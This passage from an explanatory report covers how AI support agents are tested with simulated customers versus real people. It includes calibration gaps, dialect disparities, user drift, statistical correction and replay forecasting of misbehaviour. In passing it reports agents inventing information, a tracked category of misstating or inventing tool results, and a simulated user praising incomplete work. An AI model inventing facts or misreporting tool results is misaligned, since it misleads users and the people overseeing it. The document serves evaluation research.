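Weighting can't rescue a test that contains only hard cases, because it has no results for the easy ones. The retailer can avoid this by drawing at random from both groups. Suppose a fifth of its scenarios are hard, and the agent fails in 15 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest, or 4.6 percent overall. With 200 conversations, the options are:

| Selection | Expected failures | Estimated failure rate | Standard error |
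|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 9 | 4.6 percent | 1.5 points |
| 200 hard | 30 | 15 percent | Not valid for live traffic |
| 100 hard and 100 easy, weighted | 17 | 4.6 percent | 1.3 points |

The mixed test finds almost twice as many failures as the random one and estimates the failure rate slightly more precisely. It works even if the difficulty ratings are poor, because each group is weighted by its share of the scenarios, however they were sorted. Poor ratings would only reduce the number of failures found in the hard group.

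## Simulated users compared with real people

In τ-bench and most tests like it, a language model plays the customer, because people are slow and expensive. If this simulated user is easier or harder to serve than a real customer, the measured failure rate will be wrong, however many conversations the retailer runs.

### How a simulated user works

The tester first writes an instruction that the agent never sees. It gives the customer's goal, what the customer knows and would settle for, and often a persona, such as someone in a hurry. For the retailer, it might read: "One of the two lamps in your order arrived cracked. You want your money back, but you'll take a replacement if it comes by Saturday. Your name is Ada Okafor. Give the order number, 48213, only if the agent asks."

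A program sends this instruction to the model, which writes the customer's first message. The agent looks up any records it needs and replies. The program then sends the model the instruction again, along with the conversation so far, and the model writes the customer's next message.

The instruction also specifies when the model should stop. Usually the model writes an agreed marker once the customer has what they wanted or clearly can't get it. If no marker appears, the program ends the conversation after a fixed number of messages. Some simulated users can also give up. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), which simulates people talking to role-playing chatbots, tells the model to write a quit marker when the particular person being simulated would have left.

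The table compares an invented simulated customer with a plausible human one who has the same problem:

| Point in the conversation | Simulated customer | Human customer |
|---|---|---|
| Opening message | "Hi! One of the two lamps in my order arrived cracked. I'd like a refund, please, or a replacement if it can arrive by Saturday." | "lamp is broken" |
| The agent asks for the order number | "Of course! It's 48213." | "dont have it, its under okafor" |
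| The agent opens an older lamp order | "Thank you for checking. I believe that's a different order. Could you look at 48213 instead?" | "no" |
| The agent offers a replacement in ten days | "I understand. In that case, I'd prefer the refund. Thank you!" | "thats no good" |
| Ending | Writes the marker | Closes the window |

The human customer is harder to serve because the agent has to find the order from a surname, work out what "no" refers to, and ask why ten days is too long.

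Simulated users tend to be this tidy for two reasons. The model has the whole instruction available at every turn, so it never forgets a detail or has to search for an email. It has also usually been trained as an assistant, which rewards complete and well-organised answers. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that better assistants made worse simulated users. It also found that a model with a fully detailed instruction mostly repeats it, while a model with no goal can't be steered towards a task. A support test needs the details because the grader has to know which order and refund are correct.

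### The same retail tasks with people in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues gave 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks to real people. To choose the tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They took three tasks that the agent had failed in all five runs, three that it had completed once, and so on up to three that it had completed every time. They recruited nine groups of people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in each of eight groups and 22 in the ninth. Each person received written instructions for four of the tasks and typed messages to the same GPT-4o agent. The researchers had removed names and personality cues from the instructions so that people would write in their own way.

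The agent succeeded in 45.2 percent of conversations with Americans, compared with 50.0 percent with simulated users. The differences were larger on some tasks. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with Americans. On those where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39.0 percent of the time with Americans.

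The difference between the two success rates on the same tasks is the calibration gap. Seshadri and colleagues averaged its size over the six levels of difficulty, so that errors in opposite directions would not cancel:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\left|s_i^{\text{people}}-s_i^{\text{simulated}}\right|$$

Here $s_i$ is the success rate at level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. For Americans, the average gap was 15.1 points.

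Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task that fails five times in a row may still succeed occasionally. If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, those with no success in five runs would succeed about 14 percent of the time in further runs with the same simulated user. Even with no people involved, the average gap between the original and further simulated runs would be about 8.6 points. But the choice of tasks can't explain the result at the 60 percent level, where further runs would have given about 57 percent, not 39.

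An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. On the full retail set, the same agent's success rate was almost nine percentage points higher with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer than with Sonnet 3.7. The newer model may be a more capable customer, or it may have seen the published tasks in training.

### Dialect and country

Among the American participants, the agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of conversations with white participants who mostly spoke Standard American English and 39.4 percent of those with Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. With simulated users it succeeded in 50.0 percent, which is close to the rate for the white participants but about 11 points too high for the Black participants. The average calibration gap was 11.7 points for the white participants and 20.3 points for the Black participants.

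The difference in success remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, with success rates of 52.1 and 33.4 percent, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The agent more often took the right kind of action with the wrong details when dealing with speakers of African American Vernacular English, in 39.0 percent of tasks compared with 25.2 percent. But dialect and race coincided completely in this sample, so the study can't show that the dialect itself caused the failures.

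Differences between countries were smaller. Among people aged 18 to 34, the success rate was 46.2 percent in India, 43.7 in Nigeria and 43.5 in Kenya, compared with 49.2 for American speakers of the standard dialect. Chance could explain these differences. The average calibration gap was 18.9 points for the Indian participants and 13.0 for the same American group.

A retailer that tests only with simulated users would not notice that it serves one group of customers worse than another. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites a separate finding that simulated customers differ less between groups than real customers do. Giving the simulated user a nationality doesn't reliably restore those differences. When Seshadri and colleagues gave it an Indian first name and a home in Mumbai, the agent's success rate rose to 55.6 percent, further from the 46.2 percent measured with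 real users, although the average gap between simulated and real results across difficulty levels shrank by 7.9 points. With a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi, the average gap grew by 8.6 points.

The researchers also asked the simulated user to be less polite. Overall success fell from 50.0 to 46.7 percent, and 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level. Those changes in level could be random variation, because a task with an even chance of success would change level about three times in four if the researchers had repeated its five runs without changing anything.

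### Who caused the failures

Simulated and human conversations were about equally long, but simulated users asked questions in 18.8 percent of their messages, compared with 9.8 percent for people. Simulated users also used polite words in 39.2 percent of their messages, compared with 19.9 percent for people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 percent of the failures with simulated users and 24.5 percent of those with people. They blamed the user alone for 40.0 percent of the failures with simulated users and 62.2 percent of those with people.

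Real customers give wrong order numbers and misunderstand questions, and a good agent should cope with that. But some of the failures with paid participants may come from the role-play itself. A participant who overlooks the second half of the written instructions fails the task because the answer key requires both requests, whereas real customers have no such instructions to follow. The success rate may therefore be lower with paid participants than with real customers, which would make simulated users seem to inflate success more than they do.

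### 451 people and 31 simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared real people with simulated customers on all 165 retail and airline tasks in τ-bench. For each task, three of the 451 people recruited in the United States attempted it with an agent based on GPT-5.2. Thirty-one language models played the customer on the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8 percent.

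The researchers also measured how the customers behaved. GPT-4o differed from people in these ways:

| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0 percent | 1.0 percent |
| contain a polite word | 15.3 percent | 49.0 percent |
| express uncertainty | 7.3 percent | 14.6 percent |
| propose a different approach | 8.4 percent | 19.1 percent |

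In one retail task, a person and GPT-4o each played a customer returning an air purifier. The person typed only a name and postcode when the agent asked for them, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking, and the person kept telling it so. GPT-4o apologised, then told the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just said was for a different trip. A cooperative customer usually makes the agent's work easier, but in the airline task the cooperation made a mistake more likely.

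To compare simulators, the researchers built an index from six scores. Four cover behaviour: style, how the customer gives information, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react to errors. The other two compare the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings of the agent. If a habit appears at rate $M$ in the model's messages and $H$ in people's, its score is

$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

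GPT-4o, for example, scored 48 for politeness. The index is the average of the six scores. Batches of real people compared with one another scored 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and GPT-5.1 scored 73.5.

The behavioural scores are rough because they rely mostly on matching words. For example, the word "instead" counts as a change of approach even if the agent has done nothing wrong. The comparison may also understate the differences, since GPT-5 screened the human conversations and discarded those in which the participant played the role badly. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. The screening probably removed some of the most erratic participants, who may have been the most like real customers.

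Even a high score would not guarantee a useful simulator. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users who were asking agents to build things such as web apps. The faults included pursuing the wrong goal, approving broken work and favouring one agent. None of the ten reliably lowered the index, and three other sets of measures caught five or six each. One fault, ending conversations too early, made the simulated users look more realistic on some measures, because simulated users normally talk for longer than people do. The researchers' own measures caught all ten faults, but the researchers had designed them after seeing what the other measures missed.

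### Why one study found inflated success and the other found errors in both directions

Both studies found higher average success with simulated users than with Americans. Seshadri and colleagues looked at each difficulty level separately, so they could see that simulated users succeeded too often at some levels and too rarely at others. If simulated users always fail a task, any error must underestimate people's success, and if they always succeed, any error must overestimate it.

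The mix of tasks determines whether simulated users underestimate or overestimate an agent's overall success rate with people. Suppose an agent succeeds on hard tasks 0 percent of the time with simulated users and 30 percent with people, and on easy tasks 100 percent of the time with simulated users and 80 percent with people. If half the tasks are hard, the average is 50 percent with simulated users and 55 percent with people, so the simulation is too pessimistic. If only a fifth are hard, the averages are 80 and 70 percent, so it is too optimistic. Seshadri and colleagues chose equal numbers of tasks at each difficulty level. In the complete retail set, agents succeed on most tasks with simulated users, which leaves more room for overestimates.

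The studies also used different agents, and Seshadri and colleagues compared real people with only one model that simulated users. In the larger study, which tested 31 models as simulated users, agents succeeded less often with the four trained to imitate people than with real people. The retailer therefore can't assume that its simulated results are too high, or subtract a standard number of points from them.

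### Making simulated users more like people

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to behave more like a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* tested this on 50 tasks by instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the human 11 percent. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from the human 6 percent, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

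*RealUserSim* calls this kind of overreaction "directive amplification" and tries to avoid it by using 7,275 profiles of real people, extracted from more than 14,000 conversations between people and chatbots. According to *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), which tested the method, each profile adds demographic traits, habits written as commands, and sample messages to the model's instruction. The profiles raised the share of behaviour that matched real users from 24.2 to 45.3 percent. On τ-bench, agents' success fell by a little over three points on average.

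More than half of the behaviour still didn't match. The profiles also come from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. Those users weren't writing to a retailer about a broken lamp, and they had no money at stake with the company behind the chatbot. The retailer could build profiles from its own transcripts instead.

Another approach is to train a model to write as a user. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM on 343,951 WildChat conversations. Given a summary of what each person wanted, the model learned to predict the person's next message or a marker for the end of the conversation. They started from a version of Llama 3 that had not yet been trained as an assistant, which worked better than retraining an assistant. UserLM's opening messages were about as varied as real ones. When GPT-4o helped simulated users with coding and mathematics, it succeeded 74.6 percent of the time with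 GPT-4o as the user and 57.4 percent with UserLM.

A simulated user can cause failures that no person would, so an agent's lower success with one doesn't prove that the simulation is realistic. On τ-bench, UserLM scored 62.0 on the index, below GPT-4o's 71.2. UserLM put almost twice as many order numbers, email addresses and similar details into each message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The researchers attribute agents' low success with UserLM and similar models to those models' trouble following complicated instructions.

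Simulated customers can write more convincing messages when they are trained on a company's own customer chats. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, trained small models on 87,677 technical-support chats from a telecommunications company. Sixteen of the company's employees then compared pairs of conversations without knowing which were real. On a rating scale like the one used in chess, real conversations scored 1,111 for realism, the best small model 1,103, and GPT-4o mini, which had only a written role description, 845.

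A program trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones was still 97.7 percent accurate on conversations from the best small model. Each simulated conversation can look plausible to a reader even when the whole set uses certain phrases too often. The customers in the real chats were also writing to human staff, and people may write differently to an AI. The study did not test whether an agent would succeed equally often with real customers and with the models trained to imitate them.

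### Deliberately difficult customers

A tester can make simulated customers deliberately difficult rather than average. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) simulates people who ask for services that don't exist, wander off the subject, lose patience or send incomplete messages. These simulated users eventually provide everything the agent needs, so the task remains possible. The agents did markedly worse with them on τ-bench and a second benchmark, and also made up more information.

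*From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas* (Zhang, Ling and colleagues) gives the tester more control, with seven adjustable personality traits and ten types of hostile customer. The retailer can use the hostile customers to find weaknesses. As with other hard tests, it can estimate the overall failure rate from the results only if it knows how common such customers are.

The model may also refuse to play a difficult customer, as happened with Claude Opus 5 in a persuasion exercise in *MIMESIS* (2026), a study that trains agents with simulated users. A retailer simulating a customer who lies about a refund should therefore check that the simulated customer actually lies.

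### When a new agent changes the simulated customer

A retailer that compares two versions of its agent will want both to face the same customers. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that simulated customers don't stay the same, because the instruction given to the model states only a few of the customer's traits and the model infers the others from the conversation, including what the agent writes. They call this change user drift.

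In one example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to two health coaches. One coach discusses his training in technical terms, so the model playing him starts to write like a serious athlete. The other makes only general remarks, and the model writes like a less active man. If the simulated man is happier with the second coach, that may be because the coach is better or because the less active man is easier to please.

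Let $L$ be the traits in the instruction, $x$ a complete type of customer, and $s_a(x)$ the success rate of agent version $a$ with that type. A randomised experiment with real people estimates the first sum below, and a simulation estimates the second:

$$\sum_x P(x\mid L)\,s_a(x)\qquad\qquad\sum_x P(x\mid a,L)\,s_a(x)$$

In the second sum, the mix of customers depends on the agent. Suppose both versions of the retailer's agent succeed with 90 percent of confident customers and 70 percent of confused ones. With equal numbers of each, both versions score 80 percent. If the new version's brisk style leads the model to play a confident customer 70 percent of the time, the new version scores 84 percent, even though it does no better with either kind of customer.

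Lin and colleagues detect drift by asking the simulated user about things the agent could not have changed, such as race or citizenship. If the answers differ between the two versions of the agent, the simulated customers differ too. They tested six models as simulated users, each asking about a book or a film that the agent had been instructed to speak either well or badly of. Most of the models described themselves differently depending on which agent they had talked to. Two of the older and smaller models showed little drift in the film conversations, perhaps because they infer less from context.

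Writing more traits into the instruction often reduced the drift, and the measured effect of the agent stabilized after a few rounds. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, adding traits did little in the conversations with agents. In a related survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the drift worse for some models, while adding answers to questions close to the subject reduced it.

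The retailer's comparisons may be less affected than those in the experiment, where the two agents had opposite opinions and the outcome was how much the user wanted to read the book or see the film. In a refund test, the goal is fixed and a program can check the payment. But the instruction seldom specifies the simulated user's patience or technical skill, and either can decide whether a conversation succeeds.

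### The case for simulation

Despite these faults, simulated users can carry out tests that people could not. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four conversations. At that pace, the retailer's 3,000 test conversations would take people about 470 hours and cost around $7,000 at $15 an hour. Simulated conversations at ten cents each would cost $300. The 300,000 conversations needed for the rarest failures would take people about 47,000 hours, and the retailer would have to pay for them again after every substantial change to the agent.

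Testing on live customers saves the cost of recruiting people, but any failures affect those customers. If a new version pays 1 percent of refunds to the wrong person, a live trial with 3,000 refunds will misdirect 30 of them. A simulation moves no money and leaks no customer data. It also gives testers more examples of rare situations. A request that makes up one in 10,000 conversations reaches the retailer about 20 times a month, but a tester can produce 200 versions of it in an afternoon. Paid participants can't fully replace simulated users either, since they are also playing a role.

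The strongest practical evidence comes from Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank tests the agent that handles card deliveries and related requests. A planning model divides the test conversations among types of request and styles of customer. Simulated customers then talk to the agent, and another model generates consistent results for the agent's tool calls, so no real card is blocked or reissued.

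The researchers took four versions of the agent that had already served customers and compared 250 simulated conversations per version with 1,000 real ones. The versions' average scores in simulated conversations were highly correlated with their scores in real ones. But four versions is a small sample, and a random ranking of four would match the true order one time in 24.

The live results are more convincing. Nubank screened 29 configurations of models and settings in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, then tested the chosen model on real customers against the one in use. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for human support rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. In an earlier live test, a version developed with the help of simulation raised a satisfaction score by 36.69 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Testing all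 29 configurations live would have taken far longer and exposed customers to the weaker ones.

Some of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator, but the live results came from real customers. Other companies have less evidence. *CARE* (2026), for example, also tests a working customer-service agent with simulated users, but says it has not yet measured how closely they match real ones.

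Nubank uses simulation only to choose which versions to test live, so the simulated success rate doesn't have to match the real one. The simulation only has to rank versions well enough that the good ones pass. The live tests confirmed versions that had passed, but they can't show how many good versions failed the simulation, because those never reached customers.

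## How much realism is enough

How realistic a simulated customer must be depends on the decision the test will inform. Suppose the retailer's limit for unhelpful answers is 5 percent. If a simulated test gives an upper bound of 1 percent, the retailer would still be right to release the agent even if the simulation understated the failure rate by three points. If the bound is 4.8 percent, understating the rate by half a point would make the release a mistake.

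### Four standards of realism

A simulated customer can write like a person, behave like one, produce the same agent success rate as real customers, or lead the company to the same release decision as real customers would. Meeting one of these standards doesn't guarantee meeting the next.

Employees of a telecommunications company found simulated chats almost as realistic as real ones, but simulated customers can write realistic messages and still make different choices from real customers. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) took real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, cut them off partway, and had a language model write the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages by the customer's attitude.

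The simulated messages closely matched the real ones for customers who later paid. For those who didn't, 25.1 percent of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5 percent of the simulated ones. Real customers said "not now" and stopped replying, while simulated ones asked about the price. Telling the model it could lose interest mostly shifted the error to the customers who did buy. A retailer that tests its agent on simulated customers could therefore overestimate how many real ones will accept store credit instead of a refund.

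Realistic behaviour in simulated users doesn't guarantee a realistic success rate. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 71 out of 100 on the four behaviour scores and MiniMax-M2.5 averaged 59, but Gemini had the larger average calibration gap, at 20 points compared with 9 for MiniMax. Habits such as politeness may have little effect on whether the agent finds the right order.

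Tests with simulated customers can give the correct success rate and still lead to the wrong decision if they misjudge how often serious failures occur. Suppose the retailer allows wrong statements of policy in at most 0.5 percent of conversations. The agent fails in 4 percent of conversations with both simulated and real customers. With simulated customers, it misstates policy in 0.3 percent of conversations, and the other failures are unhelpful answers. With real customers, it misstates policy in 0.8 percent, so the retailer would release an agent that it should hold back.

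### Finding faults, ranking versions and stating a failure rate

Finding faults requires the least realism. Suppose the retailer's refund tool doesn't check whether it has already refunded an order. A clumsy simulated customer that sends the same request twice gets two refunds and exposes the fault, even if no real customer would write that way. The test would miss the fault if the simulated customer wrote fluently but thanked the agent and left after the first refund.

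A simulated customer's approval can also hide a failure. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a simulated user asked two agents for a YouTube channel package, including a logo and a banner. One agent delivered both images, while the other delivered only instructions for making them with a different program. The simulated user called both results "perfect". A tester looking for faults should therefore check the agent's work directly.

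A simulation can get the success rates of two versions wrong and still rank them correctly, but its errors must affect both about equally. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested this with simulated users of search engines. Each simulator ranked ten search systems, and Zerhoudi compared its ranking with one based on relevance judgements. On one set of search logs, a program could tell two of the simulators from real users about equally well, but their rankings differed greatly in accuracy. One put 4 of the 45 pairs of systems in the wrong order. The other, which ignored whether results were relevant, got 21 wrong, little better than guessing. On another set, the simulator easiest to tell from real users ranked the systems best, with one pair wrong.

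Those ten systems differed widely in quality, but two versions of a support agent may be nearly equal. *AutoSim* (2026), another simulator for search, ranked systems well when they clearly differed. Among the six closest systems, it ordered about 10 of 15 pairs correctly on one year's data and 14 on the next year's.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the most realistic simulator was not the best at ranking agents when they compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator that best matched users' overall behaviour ordered about 26 of 36 pairs of agents correctly. A less realistic one ordered about 30 correctly, though a difference of four pairs could be chance.

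More simulated conversations don't necessarily improve a ranking. *SimGym* (2026) used simulated shoppers to predict whether changes to online shops would make people add products to their carts more or less often. It predicted the direction correctly for 67 percent of shops with 50 simulated shoppers per shop and for 73 percent with 300, but increasing the number to 700 added little.

Nubank allows for this limit by using simulation only to screen versions before live tests. Alcobaça and colleagues set the passing criterion before each comparison and leave small or ambiguous differences to the live tests.

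Tests need the most realism when they are used to estimate a live failure rate. An error that affects two versions equally cancels out when they are compared, but it remains in an estimate of a single version's failure rate. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) simulated 67 past marketing experiments and found that an ordinary language model systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Calibrating the simulation with data from before each experiment cut the squared error by a factor of about 77, after they removed the noise in the real measurements.

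Carmakers also check simulations against real measurements. Under the European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, a manufacturer can use simulated tests as evidence if it shows that the simulation is accurate enough for its intended use. This involves comparing simulated tests with physical ones, for example on when the vehicle starts to brake. The retailer can make a similar comparison by giving some of its test tasks to both people and simulated customers.

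### Correcting a large simulation with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference combines a few trusted measurements with many predictions that are easier to obtain. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who use machine-learning models to predict what would be expensive to measure. For the retailer, the measurements are conversations with people and the predictions are simulated conversations.

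People and simulated customers both attempt the same $n$ tasks, and simulated customers alone attempt another $N$. The estimated failure rate with people is

$$\hat p = \bar y_n + \lambda\left(\bar s_N - \bar s_n\right)$$

Here $\bar y_n$ is the failure rate with people, $\bar s_n$ is the simulated failure rate on the same tasks, and $\bar s_N$ is the simulated rate on the additional tasks. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the simulation influences the estimate. In the original method it is 1. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, choose the weight that makes the estimate most precise:

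$$\lambda=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y,s)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(s)}$$

Suppose the retailer gives 200 payment disputes to both people and simulated customers. The agent fails in 40 with people and 20 with simulated customers, including 16 disputes in which it fails with both. In 3,000 additional simulated disputes, it fails 12 percent of the time. The covariance is 16/200 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.06, and the variance of the simulated results is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. The weight is therefore 0.06/(1.067 × 0.09), or 0.625, and the estimate is

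$$0.20+0.625(0.12-0.10)=0.2125$$

The simulation alone would have given 12 percent, far below the corrected estimate of 21.3 percent. The corrected estimate is slightly higher than the 20 percent measured with people because the simulated customers had more trouble with the additional disputes, which suggests that the other 200 were a little easier than usual.

The correction removes the simulation's bias, but it improves precision only modestly. The standard error falls from 2.8 percentage points with people alone to 2.5. The improvement depends on the correlation $r$ between the paired outcomes, which is 0.5 in this example. With unlimited additional simulation, $n$ human conversations are worth

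$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

At a correlation of 0.5, the 200 human conversations are worth about 267. At 0.9, they are worth about 1,050.

| Correlation | Worth of 200 human conversations with 3,000 more simulated ones | Worth with unlimited simulation | Human testing saved with unlimited simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 218 | 220 | 9 percent |
| 0.5 | 261 | 267 | 25 percent |
| 0.7 | 370 | 392 | 49 percent |
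| 0.9 | 831 | 1,053 | 81 percent |

A weakly correlated simulator may cost more than it saves. At the prices used earlier, a human conversation costs about $2.33 and a simulated one 10 cents. With a correlation of 0.5, the retailer would spend $300 on 3,000 additional simulated conversations and gain as much precision as it would from 61 human conversations, which cost about $140. With a correlation of 0.9, the same $300 would replace about $1,470 of human testing.

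A better simulated customer can't always raise the correlation to 0.9, because the agent's own results vary between runs. If the intraclass correlation is 0.7, even a simulated customer that behaved exactly like people would produce results that had a correlation of only 0.7 with theirs when each task was run once. Running each simulated task many times and averaging its failure rate would raise this to $\sqrt{0.7}$, or 0.84. The 200 human conversations would then be as informative as about 667 on their own.

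Choosing the weight from the data matters most when the correlation is low. Suppose the human and simulated outcomes vary equally and their correlation is 0.3. Even with unlimited simulation, 200 human conversations then give an estimate only as precise as 143 human conversations would alone if the weight is fixed at 1, compared with 220 if the weight is chosen from the data. In large samples, an estimate with a weight chosen this way is never less precise than one from human data alone.

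*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies the method to comparisons between language systems and tests it on six machine-translation datasets. The results show that the share of human work saved is approximately the square of the correlation between human and automatic score differences. To compare two versions of its agent, the retailer therefore needs simulated customers that agree with people about which tasks the new version handles better or worse. It isn't enough for simulated and human results to correlate highly for each version separately.

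The correction is valid only if the retailer chooses the 200 shared tasks at random from the same set as the rest. If the retailer gave people only short tasks, it would be applying the simulation's error on short tasks to long ones. The correction also can't remove any difference between paid participants and live customers. It can't help with the rarest failures either, because the 200 human conversations will almost certainly contain none of them.

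A correction measured on one group of people may help with another, but without the same statistical guarantee. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models answer 60 opinion-survey questions as people from 12 countries. Subtracting the average error measured in seven countries reduced the error in the other five from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The remaining error would still be far too large for a release decision with a 5 percent limit.

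### Comparing several simulated customers

The retailer can check how much its result depends on the simulator without recruiting anyone. Seshadri and colleagues recommend running the same scenarios with several language models playing the customer. If the failure rate is 2 percent with one model and 7 percent with another, the choice of model determines whether the agent passes, and the retailer needs human data. If every model gives about 3 percent, the result doesn't depend on that choice, but all the models could still be wrong in the same way.

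In Zerhoudi's survey experiment, 58 percent of the variance in the errors was common to all six models, so disagreement among the models was an imperfect warning that an estimate was wrong. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as wrong if it was more than ten percentage points off. The models disagreed more about a wrong estimate than a right one 71 percent of the time when estimating one country's answers, and 87 percent of the time when estimating the difference between two countries. The second figure was higher because much of the shared error was the same in both countries and cancelled out.

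For the retailer, this suggests that agreement between simulators is better evidence about the difference between two versions than about either version's failure rate, but it is still weak evidence. Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of the comparisons with the most disagreement, as if sending them to people to check. Among comparisons that the data could settle, this reduced the share that were wrong from 63.7 percent to 54.8 percent.

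### Testing with the worst plausible customers

The retailer can also test each persona separately and use the worst result. Suppose the agent gives unhelpful answers to 2 percent of patient simulated customers, 3 percent of terse ones and 4.5 percent of confused ones. Any mix of these customers will have a failure rate of at most 4.5 percent, so the retailer doesn't have to know how common each type is. But it needs enough conversations with each type to keep the upper bound on that type's failure rate below 5 percent.

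This ceiling doesn't apply to real customers who are harder to serve than any of the personas. A result above 5 percent is also inconclusive, because the overall rate could be acceptable if difficult customers are rare.

A difficult persona can also be unfair to a new agent. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) gives the example of a simulator that learns from past conversations to play a "frustrated user booking a flight". The old agent's unhelpful answers may have caused the frustration in those conversations, but the simulator may learn to write angrily whatever the agent does. If the retailer trained its angry persona this way, a new version that solved the customer's problem at once could still face complaints about answers it never gave.

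## Replaying real conversations and making the test environment believable

A company that already serves customers through an AI can test a new version on a large supply of real customer messages. This method, called replay, removes the need to invent customers, but it can't show how a customer would have answered the new version's replies. The new version also needs tools and records that resemble the live ones.

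### From old conversations to a forecast

OpenAI calls its version of replay Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues tested it on ChatGPT in five steps:

1. They drew user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, so each kind of request appeared about as often as it did in live traffic. They kept the conversation up to that message and deleted the rest.
2. The new model wrote the next reply.
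3. An automated audit searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. A language model graded every reply for each tracked kind of misbehaviour, using instructions that the researchers then left unchanged. The share of replies it flagged became the forecast for live service.
5. After release, the same grader marked real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compared the results with the forecast.

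Suppose a customer told the retailer's old agent that a lamp had arrived cracked, the agent asked for the order number, and the customer gave it. A replay would show the new agent those three messages and record what it does next.

The fifth step makes the method unusually easy to check, because a forecast of 25 cases per 100,000 replies can turn out to be wrong after release, unlike a score on a set of difficult prompts.

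The study used about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the results of a tool. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, so its results apply only to the remaining conversations.

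For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered their forecasts, filing them and the scoring rule before seeing the outcomes. They filed a first set before the release in March and a second in April, after improving the simulation but before anyone on the team had looked at the live results. OpenAI therefore didn't have the second set when it decided to release the model. The forecasts for the earlier releases were all retrospective.

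### How good the forecasts were

The live rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next in 13 cases. Replaying real conversations correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92 percent), while OpenAI's difficult prompts correctly predicted 7 (54 percent).

That comparison slightly overstates replay's advantage. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they predicted no change because no model had ever failed them. Excluding extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times. Replay's advantage is therefore limited to large changes, and the evidence for it comes from a small number of cases.

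Replay can also forecast how often a failure will happen. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. That is accurate for events that happen a few times in 100,000 replies, but may not be accurate enough for a release decision. If the retailer's replay forecast wrong policy statements in 0.4 percent of conversations, an error of that size would put the true rate at either 0.27 percent, which is under the limit of 0.5 percent, or 0.6 percent, which is over it.

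The simplest possible forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. On the preregistered score, replay did not beat it. The score for each kind of misbehaviour was

$$-\left[\frac{K}{N}\ln p+\left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

where $p$ is the forecast rate and $K$ the number of failures among $N$ live replies. The score is lowest when the forecast equals the observed rate, and it rises as the observed count becomes less likely under the forecast. Replay had the better score for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average was slightly worse ($p = 0.66$ in a test of whether replay was better). The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

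| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
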